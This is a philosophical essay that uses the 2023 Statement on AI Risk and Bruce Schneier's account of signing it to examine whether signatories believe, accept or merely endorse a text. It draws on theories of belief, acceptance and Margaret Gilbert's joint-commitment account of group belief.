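# Do Signatories Believe What They Sign? Group Belief and Joint Acceptance in Expert Statements on AI Risk

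## What a signature might mean

Experts often warn the public about a danger together, in a panel's report or a letter with many signatories. Since 2023, several such texts have dealt with the risks of artificial intelligence. Readers usually assume, perhaps mistakenly, that everyone who signs such a text believes what it says. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about the signatories and partly on the older philosophical question of what it takes for a person or group to hold a view. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, signed one of these texts in May 2023 and within days explained publicly that he did not believe the newspapers' interpretation of it.

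The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the statement on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

On 1 June, Schneier wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that the press coverage had surprised him. The New York Times had published Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), and the BBC's headline was "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," Schneier wrote. He thinks that the risk from AI resembles the risks from pandemics and nuclear war, and that people should therefore take it seriously but not panic. He wrote that this was what he had thought he was signing.

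He explained that he read the sentence that way because he had a recent talk in mind. At the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting, he had argued that the human species is becoming too powerful for its systems of governance, citing the internet, AI, synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and nuclear weapons. He worried that misaligned incentives and hacking could have catastrophic consequences for society. In the statement he saw three things he would put "in the same bucket", and he thought we could surely spend the same effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". Looking back, he wrote that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparisons.

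On the day of the release, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that most signatories probably think runaway AI is far off and will need a scientific advance that nobody can foresee. In the rest of his post, Schneier agreed with them, and also agreed that more urgent harms from AI deserve more weight. He quoted his 2018 book, *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, where he called the fear of AI more a mirror of our society than a sign of the future. He still thinks people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robotics, because such systems act directly on the physical world. He ended the post by writing, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements."

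This is one man's account of his own thinking, written after the headlines had put him in an awkward position. Still, the talk and the book both predate the statement and fit what he says he was thinking. He did not ask the Center to remove his name.

### The statement and its release

The Center for AI Safety put a preamble above its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In it, the Center wrote that people were increasingly discussing many important and urgent risks from AI, but could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The Center intended the statement to overcome this difficulty and open up discussion, and also "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously".

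In the technical sense, something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a manager privately tells each of ten employees that the office will close early on Friday. All ten know, but none of them knows whether the others do, so each might hesitate to suggest a drink at four. If the manager instead announces it in a meeting with all ten present, they learn nothing more about Friday, but they stop hesitating because each has seen the others hear it.

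Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, described the problem similarly. He told Roose that even people in AI commonly supposed there were only "a handful of doomers" (people who expect AI to end in disaster), but many had concerns that they expressed in private. For some industry leaders the letter was a "coming-out". A public list of names is a sensible way to make such concerns known, but strictly it makes common knowledge only the fact that these people signed. Their attitudes become common knowledge only if readers can tell from a signature what the attitude is, which is difficult in Schneier's case. He does take severe risks from AI seriously, so the preamble describes him well enough, but the headlines don't.

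The organisers spoke more strongly elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its headline, and described a "historic coalition" of experts who were establishing that risk as one of the world's most important problems. Hendrycks told ABC's reporters by email that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). So the people who wrote the sentence, and not only the newspapers, promoted the reading that surprised Schneier.

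More than 350 people had signed at release, by Roose's count. The statement went first to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. It then reached the big AI companies, where some staff signed. The Center verified signatures by email or personal contact. Its press release named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading AI companies. It also named three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing (Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman), and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, and DW reported that the podcaster Sam Harris and the singer Grimes did too. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The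 most conspicuous absentee was Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

Some of the signatories had not signed an earlier letter, from March 2023, in which more than 1,000 technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause on the development of the largest AI models. Altman, for example, did not sign it and complained, as Fortune (2023) recalled, that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed a sentence with hardly any nuance, which the organisers had kept short so that people who disagreed about details could all sign it.

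By its own account, the Center for AI Safety got much of what it wanted from the statement. In its review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), it claimed that the statement had moved extinction risk inside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice in public without seeming strange. It noted that the British prime minister had responded to the statement and that the president of the European Commission had quoted it in full in her State of the Union address. Both responses are on the public record, and they show that what the signatures mean matters because political leaders were reacting to them.

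The list has since grown, though its current length is hard to establish. In October 2024, sixteen months after Schneier's post, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* still had his name on it. The page divided signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and listed both Schneier and Altman in the second group. In January 2026 the same page showed fifty names and no total. Forty-nine of them are the first forty-nine names on the longer list, in the same order, so this was most likely a shortened display. Schneier's absence from it is not evidence that he withdrew.

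### Three readings

A signature on any text can show at least three different things about the person who signed it.

The simplest reading is that each signer believes the statement, so 350 names are 350 separate reports of belief. Headlines of the form "experts warn that such-and-such" depend on this reading. Schneier's post is a problem for it, because he believed the sentence as he understood it but not as the New York Times did. Even if every signer sincerely believes the words, they may not all believe the same thing.

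Alternatively, the signers may jointly accept the text as their position. A hiring committee of five might write to the dean, "We recommend Dr Okafor," even though two members preferred someone else. Those two have not lied, because the committee had to send one recommendation and the letter gives the one its members settled on, not a tally of their opinions. A person can accept a text in this way without believing it, because adopting a claim as a premise to act on differs from taking it to be true. The Center's press release refers to a coalition, and Schneier to a "group statement", which suits this reading. It is less clear that the reading fits the facts, since most signers never met to settle anything.

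The last possibility is endorsement, in which each signer publicly supports the text for their own reasons, whatever they think of each claim in it. One person might sign because they think the sentence is true, another because the subject deserves more money, and a third because a colleague asked. Schneier's account of his own signature comes close to this. He signed because he thought society should spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, and he seems to have given little thought to whether the other signers shared that reason. A few months later, he made the point more generally. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) says the public declarations about AI hide "battles among deeply divided factions", some worried about the far future, some about the chatbots and faked videos of the present, and some thinking of business revenue. This is his judgement as an observer, with no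 survey behind it, though he had signed one of the declarations himself.

A signature need not mean the same thing for every signatory. Hendrycks told a broadcaster that AI poses serious risks of extinction, so the first reading is right about him. It is wrong about Schneier if the text means what headline writers took it to mean. Both men's names were on the list, which didn't show this difference.

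### Kinds of document and kinds of content

The most plausible reading depends a good deal on how the text was written. For a consensus report, an appointed panel drafts the text, negotiates over it and issues it as a shared finding. A national academy might appoint such a panel to assess the safety of a vaccine. A member who dislikes a sentence can argue against it and may get it changed.

The organisers of an open letter fix the text before individuals add their names. The May 2023 statement worked this way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* described it as written by the Center and signed by hundreds of others. If Schneier had noticed the word "extinction" in time, he could have declined to sign, but he could not have removed the word.

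When a few people write a paper together, each of them normally sees the drafts and can object to any line. The reply by Lazar and colleagues is an essay, not a research paper, but three people wrote it this way. When they write that "we are not convinced" that extinction risk is a global priority, a reader has fairly good grounds for thinking that each of the three is unconvinced. The same "we" over several hundred names would be much weaker evidence of what any one signatory believes.

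What a signature means depends on the statement's content as well as the kind of document. Some statements make factual claims, while others make recommendations. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asks the United States government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Because this recommendation is conditional, somebody who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary could still sign it in good conscience.

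The 2023 sentence is also phrased as a recommendation, with "should be" as its main verb. The headlines turned it into the factual claim that AI poses a risk of extinction. Whether the sentence already assumes that claim depends on its exact wording. But backing a recommendation is different from believing a claim, even when the two are closely connected, because of how degrees of belief bear on each.

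A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks there is a three in ten chance of rain has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. She does not believe it will rain, but she takes an umbrella because carrying one is little trouble compared with getting soaked. Her neighbour, whose credence is 0.9, takes one too. An observer would see that they made the same choice but learn very little about how likely either thinks rain is.

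People can want the world to spend much more on preventing an event that they think improbable. Lazar and two colleagues come close to overlooking this when they challenge the signatories. They argue that if the signatories believe existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. The leaders have not done so, and the critics conclude that most signatories must think the danger lies some way off. That may be true, but the leaders would also act this way if they thought a near danger was possible but unlikely, or if they believed that a less careful company would carry on if theirs stopped.

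Schneier writes that he does not think AI poses a risk of extinction, but he never gave a probability. He may mean that his credence is zero, or that it is something like 1 in 10,000 and too small to call a "risk". Someone who put the probability at 1 in 10 could have signed the same statement because they, like Schneier, thought AI should get as much effort as future pandemics do.

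## Belief and acceptance in a single person

Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten does not believe that it will happen, but she may still plan as though it will. Philosophers call this acceptance. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished it from belief in a 1989 article, "Belief and Acceptance", and in a book, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). In the book, Cohen asks, among other things, whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors cannot help believing or what they choose to accept, and whether we should presume that people believe what they assert. Signed statements raise much the same questions.

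Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* quotes Cohen's definitions of belief and acceptance. To believe a claim p is to have a disposition "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p" when one thinks about the matter. To accept p is to adopt a policy of using p as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whether or not one feels that p is true. Suppose a juror hears about a confession that the judge then rules inadmissible. She can't make herself stop believing that the defendant confessed, but she can leave the confession out of her reasoning. If the other evidence is thin, she will vote to acquit him even though she thinks he is guilty.

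Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes Bratman's main example, in which someone has to decide whether to do a building project all at once or in two stages. Each contractor can give him only a range of possible costs. Say the carpenter quotes £20,000 to £30,000, the plumber £10,000 to £16,000 and the electrician £8,000 to £14,000, and the owner has £55,000. The midpoints add up to £49,000, which he can afford. But running out of money with the roof off would be much worse than building in two stages, so he takes it for granted that everyone will charge the maximum, £60,000 in total, and splits the project. When a friend then offers him a bet on the final bill, in which the closest guess wins,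 he guesses £49,000.

The owner believed all along that the bill would come to about £49,000, but for budgeting he accepted that it would be £60,000. If each contractor independently has a one in ten chance of charging the maximum, the chance that the bill will reach £60,000 is one in a thousand.

Bratman describes five pressures: mistakes that are worse in one direction than the other, the wish to simplify one's reasoning, the needs of cooperation, special relationships, and the need to take something for granted before one can plan at all. His example of the last is a soldier who writes in a letter one morning that he doubts he will survive the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be there to carry it out.

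Paglieri thinks that none of this requires a separate attitude. In his view, the owner is cautious because he believes that a very high bill is unlikely but possible, and he badly wants to avoid financial trouble. That explains his caution but not his calculation, in which he uses £60,000 as the cost and leaves out its probability. The disagreement matters little to someone reading a signed text, because on both accounts the owner does not believe that the bill will be £60,000.

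Two other well-known uses of "acceptance" can cause confusion. For Robert Stalnaker, to accept a claim is to treat it as true in some way, and belief is one of several ways of doing so. Everyone who believes a claim therefore accepts it. For Bas van Fraassen, who was writing about scientific theories, a physicist who accepts a theory of electrons believes that it is right about everything anyone could observe and commits herself to working with it, but she need not believe that electrons exist. Cohen's and Bratman's uses suit signed texts better, because they allow a person to accept a claim that she thinks is false.

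### How the two attitudes differ

The clearest difference is that people can choose what to accept but can't directly choose what to believe. If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe by noon that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, you can say that it is, but you can't make yourself believe it. Alston writes that if he tried, he "wouldn't know what button to push". Bennett tried to explain why belief is like this in *Why is Belief Involuntary?* and reported that he had failed. People do have some indirect influence over their beliefs, for instance by reading only one side of an argument. There are also limits to what they can accept. In Alston's example, a defensive captain in American football thinks that the other team will probably run through the middle, accepts that they will, and lines up his players accordingly. He could not have accepted that their quarterback would take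 the ball and run the wrong way.

Belief also depends on evidence, while acceptance can depend on other things. Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, adapts an example from G. E. M. Anscombe about a man with butter on his shopping list. The shop has no butter, and he buys margarine. He may think it is butter, or he may know it is margarine and cross butter off the list anyway. His reaction to the label would show which. If he thought he was buying butter, he has made a mistake and will put the packet back, but if he knew it was margarine, he learns nothing new from the label.

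It helps to ask what would make a person give up a claim. If she would drop it on learning that it no longer served her purpose, she was only accepting it. But not everyone who only accepts a claim would drop it for that reason, because people also accept claims on evidence. Alston imagines a philosopher who weighs the arguments about free will and decides that they favour it. She announces and defends this position, but the objections impress her too much for her to feel sure, so she only accepts it, even though all her reasons are evidence.

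What a person accepts can vary with the setting. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the example of a lawyer who believes that her client is guilty but accepts his innocence while she tries the case. For the trial she looks for other suspects and alibi witnesses, but at brunch with her friends she goes back to thinking that he did it. If she believed that he was innocent, she would believe it at brunch too. A person who treats a claim as true in every setting may still only accept it, since Cohen's definition of acceptance allows for a policy that broad. Alston thinks that many committed Christians pray and live by doctrines that they accept in this way without feeling sure of them.

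On Cohen's view, belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to complete certainty, but acceptance is all or nothing. The £60,000 either goes into the budget or it doesn't. Alston has doubts about degrees of belief, and is inclined to say that plain belief leaves no room for uncertainty, but he goes along with the usual view. People can accept a claim about a probability, as an insurer does when she assumes a 2 per cent chance of flooding, but then the number is part of the claim and doesn't measure how firmly she accepts it. Signing is also all or nothing. Open letters don't usually let signers put a credence, such as 30 per cent, next to their names.

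Beliefs have to fit together across all the contexts of a person's life, but acceptances don't. The building owner would contradict himself if he believed both that the bill would be £49,000 and that it would be £60,000, but he believes the lower figure and uses the higher one only for the budget. Within one context, though, acceptance is stricter than belief. According to Cohen, someone who accepts certain premises also accepts whatever she can see follows from them, while someone who believes each premise may still doubt the conclusion. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure of each of the 300 claims in a long report. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5 per cent, so she can reasonably believe each claim and also believe that the report contains a mistake. But if she accepts each claim as a premise for policy, she also has to accept that all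 300 are true.

### Supposing, pretending and compromising

People can go along with a claim without believing it in several other ways. Supposing a claim commits them to very little. A student who says "suppose there is a largest prime number" wants to see what follows, and she drops it once she has derived a contradiction. She makes no plans that depend on it. Alston thinks that accepting a claim means regarding it as true, so he counts even some planning as mere assumption. On his view, the football captain could line up his players on a hunch without accepting it. But this would also mean that Bratman's building owner, who uses the £60,000 figure while regarding it as almost certainly wrong, doesn't accept it. People who write policy often use cautious figures in the same way.

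Pretending is harder to separate from acceptance. In another of Shokri's examples, two friends playing chess agree to use a captured black queen as a second white queen. Neither believes that the piece is white, but both choose their moves as though it were, which is very close to accepting that it is. The difference is plainer when someone pretends for an audience. A lawyer who only pretended that her client was innocent would stop when the jury left the room, whereas one who accepted it would keep acting on it in private, for example by looking for a witness to his alibi.

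A compromise leaves open what each person does with the result. Shokri describes ten friends who choose Banff for a camping trip, and considers the possibility that they settle on it because everyone's first choice was unacceptable to the others. One of them may tell people that Banff is the best option but never use that claim as a premise, so that she goes somewhere else when she plans her own trip next summer.

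### Backing a theory without believing it

In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher uses "endorsement" to mean an attitude that a researcher takes towards the theory she is working on, which is narrower than publicly backing a text. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's bright colours warn predators that it is poisonous. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use their colours to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely to be right, but she takes up the signalling theory because hardly anyone is working on it. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, but away from work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

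Fleisher sets seven conditions for endorsement in this sense. Ellie must be disposed to assert the theory, consider herself obliged to defend it, reason from it, plan her research around it, and stay committed to it when some evidence goes against it. She must not know it is false. Finally, she must aim to promote healthy inquiry, which requires people to pursue theories that are not yet the favourites. The first five apply only within her field of research.

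Ellie's attitude differs from belief because, as Fleisher puts it, you should not believe something that you think is more likely false than true, but Ellie may endorse such a theory. Her attitude also differs from acceptance for practical purposes. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics knows that the theory is strictly false, but uses it because it works well enough. Unlike Ellie, the engineer isn't hoping that her theory will turn out to be true.

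Fleisher has to explain which reasons for endorsing a theory count. Suppose hungry scientists think less clearly, and the laboratory working on one theory is next to a good sandwich shop. Endorsing that theory would then help inquiry a little, but nobody thinks this is a scientific reason to endorse it. Fleisher replies that a reason must also meet the internal standards of the field. Those standards allow a researcher to consider how many others are already working on a theory, but not whether its laboratory is near a sandwich shop.

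Ellie may seem insincere when she asserts a theory that she doubts. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher argues that endorsement can be sincere because it does not deceive anyone. Fleisher (2019), in *Endorsement and assertion*, adds that researchers sometimes assert a theory to advocate for it and sometimes to add to the information that the whole field relies on.

This seems right for a seminar, where everyone knows people argue for their own theories. It is less convincing for an open letter, because most readers will assume the experts are reporting what they have found. Fleisher himself says that laypeople should defer to experts about what a theory means for society. Laypeople can't sensibly do that if the experts are telling them which theory the experts have decided to champion. According to *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003), the philosopher Richard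 Jeffrey thought that scientists should not endorse theories at all, but should assign probabilities to them and let other people use the numbers as they see fit. On that view, an expert would help the public more by publishing her credence than by signing a letter.

### Four signers

Suppose four engineers, who each advise a haulage firm, sign a letter to the council saying, "The main beam of the Harbour Road bridge is cracked." The local paper reports that experts have found a dangerous crack.

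Ruth has studied the bridge and believes it has a cracked beam. Martin thinks the beam is probably sound, but he accepts as a premise that it is cracked when deciding what traffic to allow, because a collapse would be much worse than a detour. Helen is almost sure the beam is sound. She signs the letter only because the council hasn't inspected a bridge in ten years and she expects the letter to embarrass the council into starting inspections. Tom has seen the fine surface cracks that most old concrete has, and he thinks the letter is about those. By his own account, Bruce Schneier was in Tom's position when he signed the 2023 statement on AI.

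The letter shows four identical endorsements. To tell the signers apart, a reader would need to know things like these:

| Signer | Credence that the crack is dangerous | Sends lorries over the bridge? | After an inspection finds only surface cracks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 0.9 | No | Admits that she was wrong |
| Martin | 0.1 | No | Starts using the bridge again |
| Helen | 0.01 | Yes | Is pleased that the council looked |
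| Tom | 0.01 | Yes | Says that this is what he signed |

Only the last column separates all four people, and nobody can fill it in until someone inspects the bridge. Ruth and Martin both keep their lorries off the bridge, but their credences differ. A bet would reveal the difference, as it did for the building owner, because Martin would bet that the beam is sound even while sending his drivers the long way round. Helen and Tom would make the same bet and use the same road. The quickest way to catch Tom's misreading, without waiting for an inspection, is to ask him to put the sentence in his own words.

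Asking signers why they signed may not reveal what they think of the claim, because signing is an action and even people who believe a text need a reason to sign it. Ruth may well say, "I signed because I wanted the council to inspect the bridge", and Helen could say the same. Unlike Ruth, Helen signed *only* for that effect, and she neither believes the claim nor bases her plans on it.

Surveys have a related weakness. Alston points out that people use "believe" for almost any positive attitude to a claim, so someone who only accepts it may tick "yes" in good faith. He also lists six signs of belief. A believer tends to say yes when asked if the claim is true, feel that it is true when she considers it, believe what she thinks follows from it, use it as a premise, show surprise if it turns out false, and act on it. On his account, someone who only accepts the claim shows versions of all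 these signs except the feeling, which is the one other people can't observe.

Soter argues that acceptance takes effort, because people have to notice when their real belief is about to guide them and stop it. They may fail to do this when they are tired or distracted. If she is right, what a signatory says in an unguarded moment, or wrote before anyone asked her to sign, is better evidence of her beliefs than a prepared statement defending the letter. But Soter allows that someone who accepted a claim with complete success could reason and act exactly as a believer does. Only the effort would then distinguish the two, and an outsider would have little chance of detecting it.

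The tests can also fail because of what the text says. Martin could have believed the engineers' letter if it had read, "There is a serious risk that the main beam is cracked". His credence of one in ten was too low for him to believe the original sentence, but a one-in-ten chance of a crack is a serious risk when the bridge might fall down. A reader must therefore settle whether a warning is about an event or the risk of one before judging whether someone with Martin's credence believes it or only accepts it.

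Some people are in between believing a claim and not believing it. A researcher might say, and feel when she reads the latest papers, that AI will probably end civilisation within ten years. She might also pay into a pension that she can't draw on for thirty years, and never think of the two together. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that when people's conduct goes against what they profess, we should sometimes neither say that they believe the claim nor deny it, but describe in more detail what they are disposed to do. If the researcher signed a letter predicting catastrophe, an accurate account of her would mention both her alarm at the papers and her pension.

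## When a group can be said to believe something

Newspapers reported the 2023 statement on AI risk as the view of "experts" and "industry leaders", which are groups. People often attribute views to groups, saying that the union believes management is being unreasonable, or that the jury thinks the witness lied. A union has no mind of its own, so philosophers have asked what must be true of its members when someone correctly says that it believes something.

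The simplest answer is that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do, which philosophers call the summative account. Anthony Quinton argued for it in "Social Objects" (1975), where he wrote that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphor and an indirect way of talking about its members. Gilbert and Pilchman quote his example in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. To say that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions is to say that all or most industrial workers are. L. Jonathan Cohen took much the same view, but added that someone who attributes a belief to a group sometimes means that most of its official representatives hold it.

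Although Quinton used the word "metaphor", he thought sentences attributing beliefs to groups could be true. Others regard them as useful fictions that are strictly false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* objects that courts hold tobacco companies responsible for what they meant to do, and that nobody holds a company metaphorically responsible. Quinton can avoid this objection because, on his view, the beliefs are real and belong to the members. His account is also easy to check, at least in principle, because a pollster could ask the members what they believe.

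The simple summative account gives some odd results. Suppose everyone in a philosophy department believes that eating meat is wrong, but keeps quiet for fear of what the others would say. On this account, the department believes that eating meat is wrong, though hardly anyone would say that it does. A stronger version of the account therefore also requires it to be common knowledge in the group that most members believe the claim, and in this department it isn't.

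### Two committees with the same members

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose work started most of the present debate, argued that even the stronger version counts too many things as group beliefs. Her test case is a pair of college committees with the same members. In the Internet Encyclopedia's version, the same people happen to sit on two office committees, one writing a dress code and the other assessing a new phone system. They all think spandex is unsuitable for work, and this is common knowledge among them. The dress code committee takes this view, but the phone committee has no view about spandex. The summative account implies that the phone committee believes it too, because its members do.

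One might reply that spandex is irrelevant to the phone committee's work. Shokri reports that Jennifer Lackey, who defends a view close to the summative one, understands Gilbert's argument this way. Lackey's example is a group of academics who all believe that the best red pepper hummus in Chicago comes from Whole Foods. If irrelevance is the only problem, a summativist can add that the claim must be relevant to the group's work.

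But this addition doesn't deal with another of Gilbert's examples. The judges of a court also meet as a poetry group, and both groups have to consider the merits of the same poem, the court because of a lawsuit and the poetry group for pleasure. Gilbert thinks they could reach different opinions. Relevance can't explain the difference, because the poem is the business of both groups. A summativist could still reply that the groups are answering different questions, since a judge can consistently think that a poem is good enough to enjoy but not good enough to count as literature under some statute. That reply works only if the questions really do differ. Gilbert's simpler explanation is that the judges adopted one view as a court and another as a poetry group.

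### A view that nobody holds

The committees show at most that shared belief is not enough for group belief. Gilbert also argues that it isn't necessary. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (Townsend 2015) quotes Gilbert's example of Roz and Mark. Roz believes that no country is justified in taking up arms against another. Mark forcefully declares that a defensive war can be justified. Roz doesn't want an argument, so she says, "Yes, indeed." Gilbert thinks that either of them could now properly say, "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable," even if Mark had been saying the opposite of what he thought.

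People do this in small talk as well. In an example from Gilbert and Pilchman, Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees in order to be agreeable. When they meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her remark seems right whatever she and Joe privately think.

If these are group beliefs, no summative account is correct, because every version requires most members to believe the claim. The argument depends on "we think" sounding natural when Karen says it. It does, though a listener would be mistaken to think she was reporting two people's opinions of the weather.

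### From joint acceptance to joint commitment

Gilbert proposed an alternative in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) and called it the joint acceptance model. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) gives Lackey's formulation: a group believes p if and only if each member has intentionally and openly shown that they are willing to accept p jointly with the others, and this is common knowledge in the group.

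Members who jointly accept a claim agree to let it stand as the group's position. They needn't use it as a premise in their own reasoning, as they would if they accepted it in Cohen's sense. Karen can jointly accept that it's a lovely day and still take an umbrella when she goes out alone.

In her later work, Gilbert wrote that the members of a group collectively believe p when they are jointly committed to believe p "as a body". She had observed in 1987 that members may rebuke one another for contradicting the group's view, and she uses joint commitment to explain why.

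Gilbert and Pilchman begin with an example of personal commitment. When Jake decides to go to the shop, he commits himself to going, meaning only that he ought to go unless he changes his mind. He made this commitment alone and can end it alone. To create a joint commitment, people must openly express their readiness to commit all of them together, and separate personal decisions aren't enough. They can then end the commitment only together, unless they have some special understanding. The "ought" isn't specifically moral, since people can jointly commit to doing something wicked.

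To believe something as a body, the parties must speak and act, as far as they can, like a single person who believes it. *Augur Augurem Videns... Belief and Make-Believe in Social Life* (Żełaniec, 2015) quotes an example in which John and Doris are jointly committed to believe that Doris, who is ill, will get well. Neither has to believe it personally, and it would be hard for them to start believing it on purpose. But when they are together, neither will flatly say that she won't recover.

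### The poetry group

Gilbert often illustrates her account with a poetry discussion group. In David Kocourek's version, the members try at the end of each meeting to agree on an assessment of the poem. One evening a member says that she loves the poem, and another joins her. In the version that Żełaniec discusses, the group decides that the poem is powerful. One member doesn't think it all that good, but she nods with the rest as they decide.

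Suppose the group has six members and the doubter is Anna. By nodding, she openly expresses her readiness to let "the poem is powerful" stand as the group's view. Her nod alone doesn't commit anyone. If another member had said, "I'm not sure about the last verse", the group would have had no view, and Anna would have been as free as before. Everyone has to express readiness, and this has to be common knowledge. Here it is, because all six are in one room and can see one another nodding. If Anna had instead sent the host a private note, the other four wouldn't have known that she agreed.

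Once these conditions hold, the six are jointly committed, though none of them has promised anything. At later meetings Anna owes it to the others to call the poem powerful when it comes up, and not to question that view or anything that obviously follows from it. She doesn't have to pretend she likes it, and she can tell a visitor, "We thought it was powerful, but personally I never liked it." Gilbert calls a warning like "personally" a preamble.

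If Anna leaves out the preamble and tells the visitor that the poem is feeble, the others may rebuke her. According to Gilbert, each party to a joint commitment has a right to the others' conformity, so Anna has failed to give them something she owed them. They therefore have standing to complain, even if they decide it would be kinder to say nothing. On the summative account, it is hard to see why they would have any complaint. If six strangers each happened to like a poem and one of them stopped liking it, she would owe the others no explanation.

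Anna also cannot withdraw by deciding on the way home that she has had enough. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of Joe, a builder who gets tired of the work and walks off the site. He has broken his own commitment, but the joint commitment is still in force, and his workmates can rebuke him for leaving. Anna would have to bring up the poem again and get the others to agree to drop the view. According to the Encyclopedia, Gilbert thinks this holds even for someone the others pressured into agreeing.

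How much this demands of Anna depends on where she is and what the group believes. Gilbert discusses a human rights seminar whose members have jointly committed themselves to the view that groups can have rights. They have to express this view in the seminar, but if a friend raises doubts elsewhere, they can presumably say what they think without a preamble. Some collective beliefs restrict more than speech. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that people who collectively believe that smoking is bad have a reason not to smoke, whereas a collective belief in the big bang will hardly affect anyone's daily life.

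A summativist can accept that the poetry group believes the poem is powerful when only one member doubts it, because most members think it is. Gilbert says that the group could believe this even if none of them did. Żełaniec wonders whether her examples support so strong a claim, and suggests that if an arbitrary member may dissent, then all of them may. That doesn't follow, just as any runner in a race may finish last but not all of them can. Gilbert needs a case in which everyone dissents at once, such as Roz and Mark when Mark doesn't mean what he says.

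### Objections to joint commitment

In a review of Gilbert's 2014 essay collection *Joint Commitment*, Miller asks how expressing readiness can commit anybody. If Anna tells a friend that she is ready to commit to running a marathon, she hasn't yet committed to running one. Gilbert answers that a party who expresses readiness for a joint commitment has done everything that depends on her own will, and only the others' contributions are missing. This is plausible, because someone who signs a contract first is only ready to be bound, but when the other party signs, both are bound without the first doing anything more.

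A contract is an agreement, however, and Miller suspects that Gilbert's examples depend on agreements. In one example, Ned and Olive agree to walk to the top of a hill, then each gives up the idea of getting there without telling the other. Gilbert thinks they still share an intention to reach the top, because their joint commitment remains. Miller replies that they may still have obligations under the agreement but no longer share the intention. He also finds it unclear what kind of obligation a joint commitment creates, since it isn't moral or legal and doesn't come from friendship or convention. Miller is writing about action, but a similar point could apply to the poetry group. Perhaps Anna owes the others consistency because she went along with them, but that need not mean that the six of them believe anything.

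Deborah Tollefsen argues that Gilbert's account is circular. To know what she has committed herself to, Anna must already know what it is for a group to believe something as a body, which is what Gilbert set out to explain. Gilbert has replied that she defines the group subject of a belief in terms of joint commitment, so the definition doesn't contain the thing it defines. Another objection, in the Internet Encyclopedia, is that ordinary people may not have such a technical idea. Gilbert says they need the idea but not the name for it. She seems right, since children can complain that somebody jumped the queue long before they can define a queue.

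Gilbert's account may also leave out some group beliefs. Shokri describes ten friends who used to wear dresses but have come to think jeans are cooler since they started spending time together. They say, "We believe they're cool!" None of them ever proposed this to the others, and none would deserve a rebuke for wearing a dress tomorrow. Gilbert acknowledged in 1994 that people speak of group belief in cases that don't fit her conditions. She now claims to describe the core of the idea and regards the other cases as extensions of it. This reply answers the jeans example, but it also means that she can't infer a joint commitment from the words "they believe" alone.

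### Members who decide for the rest

Large organisations are harder for Gilbert to explain. Suppose IBM believes that its profits are lower this year than last. An assembly-line worker has not expressed readiness to let this stand as IBM's view, and may never have thought about it. Raimo Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher with his own theory of group belief, considered this a serious limitation of Gilbert's account.

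Gilbert suggests that the directors could form a collective belief in her sense, and that a convention could make it count as the company's. Members can also make a joint commitment that authorises one person to speak for all of them. Gilbert and Pilchman imagine a group whose members have jointly committed to believe, as a body, whatever their leader says in a certain setting. When the leader says there, "Eating meat is wrong," that becomes the group's belief, and a member who wasn't listening may not know what he is committed to.

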